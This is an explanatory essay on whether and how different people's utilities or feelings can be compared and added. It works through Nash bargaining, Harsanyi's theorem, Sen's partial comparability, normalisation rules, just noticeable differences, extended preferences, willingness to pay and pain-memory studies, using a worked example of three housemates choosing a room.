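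The residents cannot use the Pareto principle to choose among the three uses, because their preferences conflict over every pair. Ann and Cara prefer the quiet room to music, but Ben prefers music. Ben and Cara prefer the workshop to the quiet room, but Ann prefers the quiet room. Ben prefers music to the workshop, Cara prefers the workshop, and Ann is indifferent.

If all three rate a locked room 0, the principle would at least rule out locking it, because music and the workshop are both better for everyone. The quiet room is better for Ann and Cara and no worse for Ben, so only the strong form of the principle, not the weak one, ranks it above a locked room. Most policies that matter make someone worse off, as the choice between music and the workshop does.

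A group could treat options as tied whenever the principle doesn't rank them. This weakens Arrow's second condition, because ties no longer have to be consistent with one another, although strict preferences still can't run in a circle. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if such procedures meet Arrow's other conditions, they always give one or more members a veto. If all three residents have a veto, they are treated equally but still have no way to choose.

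### Multiplying gains over a shared fallback

The locked room can do more than serve as a bad option. Suppose it is the fallback, meaning what the residents will get if they fail to agree. They can then measure each person's gain from that point and multiply the gains together. Economists call the result the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, who used it in 1950 in a theory of bargaining. With everyone's fallback at 0, the products are:

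- quiet room: 50 × 0 × 46 = 0
- music room: 30 × 100 × 40 = 120,000
- workshop: 30 × 50 × 50 = 75,000

Dividing Ben's ratings by ten divides every product by ten, leaving 0, 12,000 and 7,500, and music still comes first. Dividing his ratings by a thousand would not change the order either, so the residents can use this rule without knowing how much feeling one of Ben's points stands for.

The units cancel because the rule compares proportions. Replacing the workshop with music doubles Ben's gain over the fallback and reduces Cara's by a fifth, while Ann's stays the same. Since 2 × 0.8 is 1.6, music's product is 1.6 times the workshop's. Ben's gain in feeling may still be smaller than Cara's loss, because the rule counts doubling a faint pleasure as much as doubling an intense one. The product is a way to divide things up when we don't know the total amount of feeling, but it doesn't estimate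 that total.

The result now depends heavily on the choice of fallback. If Cara enjoys the peace of a locked room and rates it 35, she gains only 5 from music and 15 from the workshop. The products become 15,000 for music and 22,500 for the workshop, so the workshop wins. Cara gets her way because she would lose less if the group failed to agree. That is a plausible prediction about bargaining, but it is hard to see why it should make the outcome fair. An option's product also falls to zero if one person gains nothing from it, however much the others gain. The rule breaks down for options that leave people below the fallback, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

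It is also unclear whether the rule escapes Arrow's theorem. If the locked room is just a fourth option, the ranking of music and the workshop depends on what people think of the locked room, which violates independence. The rule satisfies independence if zero has a meaning of its own, as in List's zero line. But the residents would then need to know that a rating of 0 means the same for all of them, which is a modest comparison between people.

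### Harsanyi's theorem and its missing weights

John Harsanyi took a different route in 1955 and seemed to derive utilitarianism without first comparing anyone. He used utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, so the numbers represent preferences among lotteries, not feelings. His theorem has three main premises. Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The group's preferences satisfy them too. And if everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that the group ranks options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. For the residents, leaving out a constant that affects nothing,

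*U* = *w*<sub>Ann</sub>*u*<sub>Ann</sub> + *w*<sub>Ben</sub>*u*<sub>Ben</sub> + *w*<sub>Cara</sub>*u*<sub>Cara</sub>

Under the third premise, two lotteries that are equally good for each resident must be equally good for the group, so the group's utility depends only on the three residents' utilities. If any two lotteries are mixed half and half, each resident's utility for the mixture is the average of their utilities for the two lotteries, and the group's utility must also be the average of its own two values. This holds for every pair of lotteries only if the group's utility is found by multiplying each resident's utility by a fixed weight and adding the results. If we also require the group to favour any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, all the weights must be positive.

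The theorem does not determine the weights. If we score each resident's worst use 0 and best use 1, the utilities for quiet, music and the workshop are 1, 0 and 0 for Ann, 0, 1 and 0.5 for Ben, and 0.6, 0 and 1 for Cara. Weights of 1 for everyone satisfy every premise, and so do weights of 20, 100 and 10, which match the ranges of the original ratings. With the equal weights, the quiet room wins with 1.6, against 1.5 for the workshop and 1 for music. With the unequal weights, music wins with 100, against 60 for the workshop and 26 for the quiet room.

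Choosing equal weights doesn't solve the problem, because a weight has no meaning apart from the scale it multiplies. We can divide Ben's utilities by ten and multiply his weight by ten without changing any of the group's preferences. Harsanyi later addressed the problem with the direct comparisons between people that an impartial observer would make.

Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, proves that the gap often closes if the group's preferences depart from the second premise. For example, a society might evaluate each option by combining average utility with the utility of whoever is worst off. Its preferences then change recognisably when one person replaces another as the worst off, and this change shows which of their utilities the society treats as equal. The method works for any mixture that gives some weight to the worst off, but fails if only the average counts.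 However, it recovers the comparisons implicit in a society's choices, and the society could be mistaken about how its members feel.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond gave a moral reason to depart from the second premise too. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the only good bedroom, and giving it to either would be equally good for the group. Harsanyi's premises then imply that tossing a coin is no better than giving the room to Ann. Many people think the coin is fairer, because it gives Ben a chance. Harsanyi's defenders can answer that Ben's resentment at not getting a chance is part of the outcome, but this answer fails if Ben would feel the same either way.

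Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, raised the more basic objection that the theorem may have little to do with utilitarianism, because utility derived from lotteries need not measure well-being. Suppose everyone's caution about gambles makes their lottery utility the square root of their well-being. A group that adds up lottery utilities then adds up square roots of well-being, so it satisfies Harsanyi's theorem while following a prioritarian rule.

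Harsanyi's defenders reply that choices under risk may be our best measure of amounts of good, or may even be what gives talk of such amounts a definite meaning. If Cara chooses a gamble between the workshop and music over the quiet room, she shows how much the possible gain matters to her compared with the possible loss. On this view, there is no further quantity of well-being whose square root her choices could reflect.

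The reply is somewhat convincing if well-being consists in satisfied preferences, but less so for feelings. How much a toothache hurts does not depend on whether the sufferer ever considers a gamble, and two people with equally bad toothaches might accept different levels of risk to be rid of them.

### Comparing people within limits

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had given nearly all their attention to two extremes, where comparisons between people are either exact or unavailable, and proposed a position between them. His best-known illustration is the burning of Rome. We can be confident that whatever pleasure Nero took in the fire was smaller than the combined suffering of the other Romans, even though we cannot match his feelings with theirs point by point.

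To apply this idea, we can replace the exact weight on each person's utility with a range of weights that we can't rule out. One option is better than another if it has the higher total for every weight in the range. If the option with the higher total changes depending on the weights, the pair remains unranked.

Suppose one of Ben's points stands for *w* times as much feeling as one of Ann's or Cara's. The residents' totals are then 96 for the quiet room, 70 + 100*w* for music and 80 + 50*w* for the workshop.

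| Value of *w* | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Quiet, workshop, music |
| 0.2 to 0.26 | Quiet, music, workshop |
| 0.26 to 0.32 | Music, quiet, workshop |
| Above 0.32 | Music, workshop, quiet |

If the residents are confident that *w* lies between 0.5 and 2, they can rank all three options, with music at the top, even though they disagree by a factor of four about Ben's feelings. If they know only that *w* lies between 0.1 and 1, they can't rank any pair, because each of the three pairs changes order at one of the table's boundaries within that range.

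Between these cases, knowing only a range for *w* lets the residents rank some pairs of options but not others. If *w* lies between 0.22 and 1, for example, music always has a higher total than the workshop, but either could have a higher or lower total than the quiet room. The residents can therefore drop the workshop and choose between music and quiet by some other method, such as a coin toss.

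Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, notes that Sen's approach ranks more options than the Pareto principle while requiring less than exact utilitarianism. He argues that rough comparisons are enough for many questions of public policy, such as whether to spend public money on disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. They give no answer when people's circumstances are similar.

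The approach moves the dispute to the limits of the range. If Ben's relatives insist on a range from 0.5 to 2 and Ann's on one from 0.1 to 1, the first range supports music but the second doesn't settle the choice. The residents still have an easier task than people who must agree on an exact figure, because they can choose music if they agree only that *w* is above 0.26.

Pivato also argues that some comparison between people must be possible. Education and therapy can change what people want and how they feel, so someone may in effect become a slightly different person. Yet people regularly judge that they were less happy in an old job, or that they would be happier after therapy. If they can compare themselves with past and future selves with different minds, Pivato thinks it plausible that they can make some comparisons with other people. A sceptic will answer that Ann remembers her own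 past feelings but has never had any of Ben's. The argument therefore supports comparisons across one person's life more strongly than it supports comparisons between two people.

### Unlike feelings in one person

Even one person's feelings at a single time may be too different to measure on one scale. Suppose Ann is grieving for her brother. Ben's music comforts her, but it also gives her a headache. Her rating of 30 for the music room assumes that there is some rate at which comfort makes up for a headache. If there is none, the two feelings are *incommensurable*, and her rating rests on a false assumption even before anyone adds it to Ben's and Cara's.

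Philosophers often test for this by slightly improving one of the options. Suppose Ann says that neither an evening of grief nor an evening of headache is worse. If they were exactly equally bad, she would choose the headache once it was made slightly milder. But she may well still say that neither is worse. One explanation is that grief and headaches have no common measure. Another is that they have one, but Ann can't judge it very precisely. We can't tell from the test alone which explanation is right.

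C. D. Broad and Shelly Kagan, among other philosophers, have suggested that pleasure and pain are opposite directions along a single dimension on which all experiences vary, so very different feelings could have a common measure. A violin and a drum sound nothing alike, but either can be louder than the other. Similarly, grief and a headache may share no particular sensation and still differ in how unpleasant they are.

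This view explains why we call such different experiences painful without claiming that they all share an extra ingredient of painfulness. It also avoids defining pain as whatever a person wants to stop, which would turn claims about feelings into claims about preferences. But it doesn't guarantee that the dimension is numerical. People could order sounds by loudness long before anyone invented the decibel, and one pain could be worse than another without being worse by any definite amount.

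Persson (2019), in *Why the Intrinsic Value of Hedonic Sensations Is Not Quantifiable*, argues that even simple physical pains have no numerical intensity, because being the same in intensity is not transitive. If a hot plate against the skin gets warmer in steps too small to feel, the pain at each step feels exactly as strong as the pain at the step before, yet the last pain feels much stronger than the first. If pains that feel equally strong are equally strong, no ordinary scale can record this, because each pain would get the same number as the one before it, and so the first and last would get the same number too. Persson holds that duration does not have this problem, since a sensation has at least a rough place on the same timeline as its physical cause. If he is right, Jevons could not multiply intensity by duration, because only duration has a numerical value.

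One can reply that two pains may differ slightly in strength even when the person having them notices no difference. Persson's side can ask what the strength of a pain could be, apart from how strong it feels. Even if we grant that point, numbers can represent the pattern as long as we allow a margin. We can give three successive pains the values 1, 1.6 and 2.2, and say that two pains feel equally strong when their values differ by less than 1. The second pain then feels as strong as each of the others, but the third feels stronger than the first. The values 1, 1.5 and 2.4 would do just as well, so these numbers are much less definite than a temperature, and small differences between them have no meaning.

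The residents can treat this looseness as they treated the uncertainty about Ben, by accepting only results that hold for every reasonable set of numbers. If Ann's mixture of comfort and headache could justify any rating of the music room from 0 to 60, music's total lies between 140 and 200, which still beats the workshop's 130. But the two kinds of looseness can add up. If one of Ben's points may also stand for only half as much feeling as one of Ann's or Cara's, music's total could be as low as 90, below 105 for the workshop and 96 for the quiet room. Music would still come first under either doubt alone, but with both the residents can't be sure which room should win.

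## Methods for putting different people on one scale

If the residents can't even agree on a range for how much one of Ben's points is worth, or the range they agree on is too wide to settle the choice, they could adopt a rule that fixes an exact rate. Several such rules exist, and they lead to different choices of room.

### Equal range or equal variance

The zero-one rule scores each person's worst option 0, their best option 1, and the others proportionally in between. It selects the quiet room, as we saw when each of Harsanyi's weights was 1.

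The case for this rule is that nobody knows why Ben's ratings span 100 points and Cara's only 10. He may feel more strongly, or he may just use more of the scale. The rule ignores the span, so the choice of room can't change anyone's score by more than 1. But it ignores the span even when it is tiny. If Cara had rated the rooms 49.6, 49 and 50, she would hardly care which one won, yet her scores would be the same. Supporters can reply that the rule gives everyone equal influence, as one vote each does. That is a reasonable aim, but a group that adopts it is no longer trying to find out who feels more.

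Equal variance sets each person's scale using all the options, whereas the zero-one rule uses only their best and worst. We subtract a person's average rating from each of their ratings, then divide by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance of their ratings from that average. Ann's average is 36.7 and her standard deviation is 9.4, so the quiet room scores (50 − 36.7)/9.4 = 1.41 for her and the other two options score −0.71. Ben's scores are −1.22, 1.22 and 0, and Cara's are 0.16, −1.30 and 1.14. The workshop now wins. The aim is again to give everyone equal influence, but over every pair of options. If we pick two options at random, the average squared difference between a person's scores for them is the same for everyone.

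| Method | What we divide Ann's, Ben's and Cara's ratings by | Quiet room | Music room | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 1, 1, 1 | 96 | 170 | 130 |
| Zero-one | 20, 100, 10 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Equal variance | 9.4, 40.8, 4.1 | 0.35 | −0.78 | 0.43 |

Music loses its lead under both normalisations because they divide Ben's ratings by far more than anyone else's. His 50-point gain from having music instead of the workshop shrinks to 0.5 under the zero-one rule, while Cara's 10-point loss becomes a loss of 1.

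The normalisations rank the quiet room and the workshop differently because of how Ann's ratings are spread. Two of her ratings tie at the bottom and none is near the middle of her range, so her standard deviation is large compared with that range. Ben and Cara each rate one option near the middle, so dividing by the standard deviation leaves Ann with a smaller range than theirs. Under the zero-one rule, Ann gains 1 from having the quiet room instead of the workshop, and Ben and Cara together lose 0.9. Under equal variance, she gains 2.12 and they lose 2.20.

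Both results also depend on which options the residents list. Suppose they add the locked room, which everyone rates 0. Music then wins under both rules, even though nobody has changed their mind about the original options. Ben could therefore get his music room by proposing a use that nobody wants. The zero-one totals are 2.4 for music, 2.1 for the workshop and 1.92 for quiet, and the equal-variance totals are 1.95, 1.24 and 0.96. Adding the locked room widens Ann's range from 20 points to 50 and Cara's from 10 to 50, so each of their points counts for less under the zero-one rule. Ben's range stays the same because he already had an option at 0.

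Another weakness of equal variance is that duplicate options change the scores. If the original list contains a blue music room and a green one, and each person rates the two equally, the quiet room beats the workshop by 0.70 to 0.54. The zero-one scores don't change, because a duplicate doesn't extend anyone's range.

The natural reply is to fix the list in advance. It could contain everything each person can conceive of, as in Hausman's argument, but then people with grand imaginations count as worse off. If it contains only realistic options, someone has to decide what is realistic, and that decision can determine the winner. *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024) discusses another proposal, by the philosopher Richard Bradley, which sets zero at something the person is indifferent about and gives negative numbers to anything worse. The worst option then has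 no special role, but the scale lets us compare only ratios. We might learn that Ben cares twice as much about music as about the workshop, but not whether he cares more about either than Cara does.

### The smallest difference a person can notice

A hot plate can warm in steps too small to feel, which makes it hard to give pains a number. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth used the same limit on perception to define a unit of pleasure. He proposed that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive is equal for everyone, and called this "a first principle incapable of proof".

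One method counts *just noticeable differences*, the smallest differences a person can detect. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of sugar in coffee. You like two spoons best and prefer 2 to 1.9, but you can't tell 2 from 1.95, or 1.95 from 1.9. Your just noticeable difference is therefore between 0.05 and 0.1 of a spoon. To compare people, we count how many such steps separate two options for each person, then add up the steps. Suppose Ben notices nothing smaller than ten points on his scale, while Ann and Cara notice differences of one point. Ben's 100-point preference for music over the quiet room then counts as ten steps. The totals are 96 steps for the quiet room, 80 for music and 85 for the workshop, so the quiet room wins.

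Ng derives the equality of the steps from a principle about majorities, the Weak Majority Preference Criterion. Under this criterion, a change is an improvement for a group with an even number of members if at least half prefer it and nobody prefers the reverse. People prefer one option to another only if they can perceive a difference, so the criterion covers cases in which half the group gains noticeably and the other half suffers a loss just too small to notice.

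To see how the derivation works, suppose a fourth resident, Dan, moves in. Each 1 in the table below stands for the smallest change the person concerned can notice.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Change B | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Both changes | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

If Ann and Ben gained slightly more than in change A, they would notice, and the group would be better off. If Cara and Dan instead lost slightly more, they would notice, and the group would be worse off. Assuming the group's welfare varies smoothly, change A itself must leave it the same, and so must change B. Together, the two changes move two steps from Dan to Ann and leave everyone else where they were. The same argument works for any two people, so a step must count equally whoever gains or loses it, and the group's welfare is the unweighted sum of everyone's steps.

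Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, also use just noticeable differences as a common unit, and argue that we can find them from consumers' choices alone. In an earlier draft, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2016), they show that a very weak condition on society's preferences leads to a weighted sum, in which each person's weight is the inverse of their just noticeable difference. The arithmetic is the same as in Ng's unweighted sum. Ben's steps are ten points wide, so dividing his points by ten converts them into steps.

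Counting noticeable differences can mislead because people who perceive finer differences may not care more about them. A piano tuner and her neighbour might both enjoy a concert far more after someone repairs the piano. If she can hear forty grades of improvement between the old sound and the new, and he can hear four, counting those grades gives her enjoyment ten times the weight of his. Ng's principle leads to the same result, because it lets any noticeable gain for half the group outweigh any unnoticed loss for the other half. Someone who feels strongly but perceives only large differences would do badly under it.

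A defender can answer that Edgeworth meant steps of pleasure, not of sound. The tuner may hear forty grades of tone but feel only four grades of enjoyment. I think this is the right reading of the proposal, but it gives up the advantage of relying on choices alone. When the tuner reliably chooses one piano over another, her choice shows that she can tell them apart and which she prefers, but not whether she has sharp hearing or strong feelings.

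Even one person's steps may differ in size. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference we can notice grows with the strength of the stimulus, so someone who can just tell 100 grams from 110 may need an extra 100 grams to notice a change in a kilo. As Argenziano and Gilboa note elsewhere, a logarithmic scale makes these steps equal. In the 19th century Gustav Fechner used such a scale for sensation, *S* = *K* log *R*, where *R* is the strength of the stimulus and *K* is a constant. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* questions the assumption behind this formula, asking how anyone could know that the difference between no weight and a barely noticeable weight feels as large as the difference between that weight and one just noticeably heavier. If people can't establish this about their own sensations, it is even harder to defend equality between two people's steps as a discovery.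 Edgeworth described that equality as unprovable, but we can still adopt it as a convention.

### Imagining someone else's life

We can also try to compare people by imagining what it is like to be each of them. Kenneth Arrow discussed such judgements under the name *extended sympathy*. For example, the judgement that it is better to be Ben with a music room than Ann with a quiet one compares levels. If the person judging can also rank lotteries over such positions, von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives numbers for gains and losses too.

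Harsanyi used these rankings, which philosophers call *extended preferences*, to describe an impartial observer. The observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member of the group, and asks which option would then be best. She must imagine having each person's tastes and upbringing as well as their circumstances. If *v* is her utility for being a given person under a given option, the value of music is

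(1/3) × *v*(being Ann, music) + (1/3) × *v*(being Ben, music) + (1/3) × *v*(being Cara, music)

If her utilities match the original ratings, music scores 56.7, the workshop 43.3 and quiet 32, which is the same order as the raw sums. The equal chances keep her from favouring anyone, but the common scale comes from her own judgement of how good each life is.

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, points out that Harsanyi makes two assumptions here. He assumes that the observer's choices between lotteries measure amounts of well-being, which is open to the objection about caution that Sen and Weymark raised against his theorem. He also assumes that all observers would agree, which seems unlikely. Even after imagining both lives in full detail, one observer might prefer Ann's calm and another Ben's excitement.

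An influential argument holds that everyone should rank lives in the same way once the description of a life includes the causes of the person's preferences. If Ann had exactly Ben's genes and upbringing, she would want what he wants. The philosopher John Broome objects that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Ben's upbringing would have given Ann his preferences, but she judges a life that includes it using preferences that her own upbringing caused. She could still rank that life lower than Ben does. If observers disagree, the group has to combine their rankings into one, which is the kind of problem that Arrow's theorem concerns.

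Adler's main objection is that some of the imagining may be impossible. He describes Sue Dean, a woman born in 1980, who has to compare two possible lives, one as a Cleopatra whom the Romans imprison for life and the other as a poor but happily married Shakespeare. On Harsanyi's approach, she asks whether she would rather have all of Cleopatra's traits or all of Shakespeare's. But plausibly nobody could have been born centuries before they were, in which case both situations are impossible for Sue.

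Sue could ignore the traits that she couldn't have, but some of them may affect how well a life goes. She could pretend to be Cleopatra, as an actor does, but what people enjoy in fiction is a poor guide to what is good for them. Sue might prefer the story of an addict murdered at 50 to that of a contented accountant who dies at 80. Or we could imagine that she has forgotten who she is, so that she could treat either life as one that might turn out to be hers. But she would then lack facts about herself that she needs to judge well, such as whether her parents had indoctrinated her.

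Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think that none of these repairs is necessary. They use an example from the philosopher John Perry, who notices in a supermarket that somebody is spilling sugar before he realises that he is doing it himself. Believing "I am making a mess" differs from believing that someone is, or even that John Perry is, because it concerns the believer's own place in the world. Greaves and Lederman argue that preferences can also concern one's own place in the world. Sue can rank the world as seen from Cleopatra's place in it above the world as seen from Shakespeare's, without having to make sense of a situation in which Sue Dean is Cleopatra. She doesn't have to forget who she is either, because people can prefer things they know to be false. Someone with an illness can prefer to be well while knowing she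 will stay ill.

This is a good reply to the claim that extended preferences are incoherent. It doesn't show that they are accurate about well-being, and Adler argues separately that they often aren't. An observer who cares equally about everyone might not mind whether she is the person with $20,000 or the person with $100,000 in the same society, since the society is equally good either way. Her indifference doesn't mean that the two people are equally well off.

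Adler's own solution replaces empathy with sympathy, by which he means care for a person's good. Sue, the observer, cares only about Cleopatra and asks whether, for Cleopatra's sake, she would prefer her to die of a snakebite or live on in a Roman prison. She doesn't imagine being Cleopatra. This works for comparing two outcomes for one person. But nobody can care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at once, so when the lives belong to different people, Adler asks the observer to judge directly who is better off. If all well-informed observers agree, he regards their agreement as strong evidence, and arguably a guarantee, that the judgement is true.

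Greaves and Lederman object that such a judgement is a belief about well-being, not a preference. Harsanyi's followers wanted to show how preferences alone could make one person better off than another. If Sue's "preference" is just her belief that Cleopatra was better off, it presupposes the fact it was supposed to explain. Gandjour argues that Harsanyi's and Adler's methods can show only how people's positions rank, not how strongly one person prefers something compared with another person. Adler does intend his method to compare gains and losses, but an observer who judges that Ben's gain is five times Cara's loss still needs some basis for that judgement other than sympathy for both of them.

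Greaves and Lederman don't think genuine extended preferences can provide a basis for comparing people either, and they pose a trilemma for any attempt to use them this way. The resulting ranking may conflict with people's preferences about their own lives, leave a vast number of comparisons unsettled, or require an unattractively holistic account of how preferences determine what is better for whom. The shared house illustrates the first two problems. If we follow one quiet-loving observer, she may rank being Ben without the drums above being Ben with them, though Ben wants them. If we accept only what every possible observer agrees on, few comparisons will remain.

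The trilemma concerns theories on which well-being consists in satisfied preferences. If well-being consists in feelings instead, imagining Ben's life only has to provide evidence that he gains more than Cara loses, not make it true. That evidence is as good as the impartial observer's understanding of Ben. She estimates amounts of feeling in a unit that must come from somewhere else.

### Willingness to pay

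Money is a unit that everyone already uses. A resident's willingness to pay for an option is the most they would give up to have it instead of an alternative. It has an advantage over ratings because a person who pays has to give up something else, so high numbers are no longer free. (People may still misstate what they would pay, unless the payments themselves reward honesty.)

Suppose the original ratings are fully comparable, and that spending a pound makes Ann or Ben one point worse off. Cara earns far more, and spending a pound makes her only a tenth of a point worse off. Ben would gain 50 points if music replaced the workshop, so he would pay £50 for the change. Cara would lose 10 points, but she would pay £100 to prevent it. The workshop therefore beats music by £50, although Ben's gain is five times Cara's loss. Ben and Cara would together pay £90 to have the workshop rather than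 the quiet room, and Ann would pay £20 for the quiet room, so the workshop wins overall. Willingness to pay is the strength of a feeling divided by how much it hurts to spend a pound, which depends partly on wealth.

One reply is that Cara could compensate Ben. If she pays him £75 and he would rather have that than the music room, they both gain, and Ann is no worse off because she rates music and the workshop equally. This is a good argument if Cara actually pays, and it doesn't require comparing anyone's feelings. But economists often ask only whether the winners *could* compensate the losers. Greaves and Lederman argue that this test implicitly compares people, because it treats an extra dollar as worth the same to everyone, however rich they are. If Cara doesn't pay, she gets her way because she is rich, and Ben goes without his drums.

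We could correct for wealth by counting each of Cara's pounds as a tenth of one of Ben's. Her £100 then counts as £10 against his £50, and music beats the workshop again. This works here because we assumed how much a pound means to her. In practice we would have to find out by comparing her feelings with Ben's, which using money was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Choosing the unit

In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained that nobody had found an "outside thing" against which two people's utilities could both be measured. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (August 2026), Caradonna and Raines propose a general account of what such a thing would be. Utility in their account represents preference, and they don't claim that it matches what people feel.

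Start with a good that we can add to any situation *x* in any feasible amount *t*, and write φ<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*) for the result. Adding none of it changes nothing, and adding two units and then three is the same as adding five. The good is a unit for a person's utility *u* if

*u*(φ<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*)) = *u*(*x*) + *t*

in every situation, so that each extra unit raises the person's utility by one. People's utilities are comparable, in Caradonna and Raines's sense, if the same good works as a unit for all of them. It needn't be a physical good such as money or bread. It can also be a change in the chances of different outcomes, and this makes it possible to apply the theory to the spare room. For the calculations below, suppose that each resident values a lottery at the average of the ratings of its prizes.

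A common unit must be something that everyone wants more of, and the three original uses provide none. Ann is pleased only if the chance of a quiet room goes up. Ben is then pleased only if the chance of music goes up by more than that. Both increases must come from the chance of the workshop, which is Cara's favourite. So neither the zero-one totals of 1.6, 1.0 and 1.5 nor the raw sums are in a common unit.

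If we add the locked room, common units exist, because everyone would welcome changes such as a smaller chance of the locked room and a larger chance of music. Caradonna and Raines show that several well-known methods are then the same method with different units. If the unit is a fixed shift in chances that everyone welcomes, people's utilities are the ordinary ones from lotteries, and adding them gives Harsanyi's weighted sum. If everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes, and the unit moves probability from the worst to the best, the result is the zero-one rule. If each unit instead multiplies the chance of everything except the worst outcome by the same factor, utility is the logarithm of a person's gain over that outcome. Adding these logarithms ranks options in the same order as multiplying the gains, so the result is the Nash product.

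They also prove that a planner must maximise the sum of comparable utilities if she treats people impartially, respects Arrow's Pareto and independence conditions, and uses only comparisons of gains and losses in the common unit. Arrow once said he had no objection to adding utilities, as long as there was something to add. The theorem provides a quantity to add, but usually more than one quantity could serve.

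Each row of the table below uses a different change as the unit. We divide each resident's ratings by what that resident would gain from the change, then add the results.

| Change that counts as one unit for everyone | Gains of Ann, Ben and Cara, in rating points | Quiet room | Music room | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the locked room to music | 30, 100, 40 | 2.82 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| From an even chance of quiet or the locked room to music | 5, 100, 17 | 12.71 | 9.35 | 9.44 |
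| From a 78% chance of the workshop, and otherwise the locked room, to music | 6.6, 61, 1 | 53.6 | 46.2 | 55.4 |

Everyone welcomes all three changes, and each makes a different room win. In the last row, Cara barely gains, so dividing by her gain gives much more weight to everything she cares about.

We can find a common unit to support any positive weights the residents like, including a weight that makes Ben a utility monster. With four options, we can vary three of the chances freely, and the fourth follows because they must add up to 1. That is just enough freedom to give each of three people whatever gain we want. Larger groups with varied preferences are more restricted. For lotteries, Caradonna and Raines show that the only possible common units for such groups are fixed shifts, changes that multiply chances as in the Nash product, and combinations of the two.

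The theory rules out some popular ways of adding up welfare. In one example, a government can tax either of two goods and raise the same revenue from three households. Economists often measure each household's welfare by the money it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is. Adding up these amounts gives a loss of about 1.55 from taxing the first good and 1.31 from taxing the second, so the second tax looks better. But the three households' money measures have no common unit. An equal proportional increase in everything a household consumes does work as a unit for all three. Measured that way, the losses are about 0.65 and 0.88, and the first tax is better.

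Caradonna and Raines can show that some ways of adding up utilities are incoherent, but they say that choosing among coherent units requires further economic or moral reasons. We also can't use the theory to determine which unit gives people equal amounts of feeling. Each unit raises everybody's number by one because we scaled the numbers that way, much as the residents could stipulate that moving from destitution to comfort is an equal gain for everybody.

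## What ratings of happiness and pain measure

Survey researchers usually give everyone the same scale and count everyone's points equally instead of searching for a common unit. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks hundreds of thousands of people to rate their happiness and life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and doctors ask patients to rate pain in much the same way. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, call the answers "made-up" numbers on a scale that doesn't exist, but they also defend them.

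Even someone who answers honestly has to notice the feeling, remember it and decide how high on the scale it belongs before giving a number. Two people who have felt exactly the same can differ at any of these steps.

### From a feeling to a number

Suppose Ann and Cara live with the music room for a month and feel the same as each other at every moment. At the end, each rates the month from 0 to 100. Someone has just asked Cara about the noise, so she is thinking of the drums, while Ann is thinking of the evenings when friends came round to listen. Their ratings differ because they are thinking about different parts of the month.

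In 1988 the psychologist Fritz Strack and colleagues reported that students' ratings of their general happiness barely correlated with how often they went on dates, unless the students had answered a question about dating first, in which case the correlation was 0.66. Such a large effect seems unusual, since a 2005 review by Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi found that the order of questions generally makes little difference to ratings of life satisfaction.

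Even if Ann and Cara both judge the month fairly unpleasant, they still have to express that as a number. Ann writes 30 because she takes 0 to mean the worst month she has ever had, while Cara writes 45 because she takes 0 to mean a month of torture. The economist Andrew Oswald called the rule a person uses to turn feelings into answers their *reporting function*. For ratings, List's assumption that feeling turns into readings in the same way in everyone would mean that everyone has the same reporting function.

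Finding the option with the highest total requires slightly weaker assumptions, because only gains and losses count. Each person's reporting function must be a straight line, so that every point covers the same amount of feeling, and all the lines must have the same slope.

### What people remember of a pain

In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues reported an experiment in which 32 volunteers put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 degrees Celsius for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way, then continued for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15 degrees, which was still unpleasant. The volunteers did the trials in different orders and used their free hand to record their discomfort from moment to moment. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 chose the long one, although it included all the pain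 of the short trial and more.

The physician Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in hospital patients. In a 1996 study, 154 people having a colonoscopy rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute, and afterwards judged how much pain they had felt in total. Their judgements correlated with the pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes, but not with the length of the procedure, which ranged from four minutes to over an hour.

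The two researchers and Joel Katz later tested this in a randomised trial of 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what had come before. These patients rated the pain of the final moments at 1.7 on average, against 2.5 for the others. They also remembered the whole procedure as slightly less painful (4.4 against 4.9), even though the extra minutes had made it longer. They were slightly more likely to return for another colonoscopy in the following years.

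Memory can therefore reverse a comparison between two people. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a colonoscopy on the same morning, and one point on the pain scale represents the same amount of pain for both of them.

| | Pain in each minute | Total felt | Average of worst and last minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2, 5, 8, 7 | 22 | 7.5 |
| Ben | 2, 5, 8, 7, 4, 1 | 27 | 4.5 |

Kahneman's theory predicts that people remember the pain of a procedure as roughly the average of its worst and last moments. If Ann and Ben remember theirs this way, Ann will report the more painful morning, even though Ben went through everything she did and then had two more minutes of pain.

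If we want to weigh feelings, the felt total is a better measure than the remembered total. It's hard to see how extra pain could have made Ben's morning less painful. A drug that erased all memory of an operation without dulling the pain would reduce the remembered total to zero, but most people would still want an anaesthetic.

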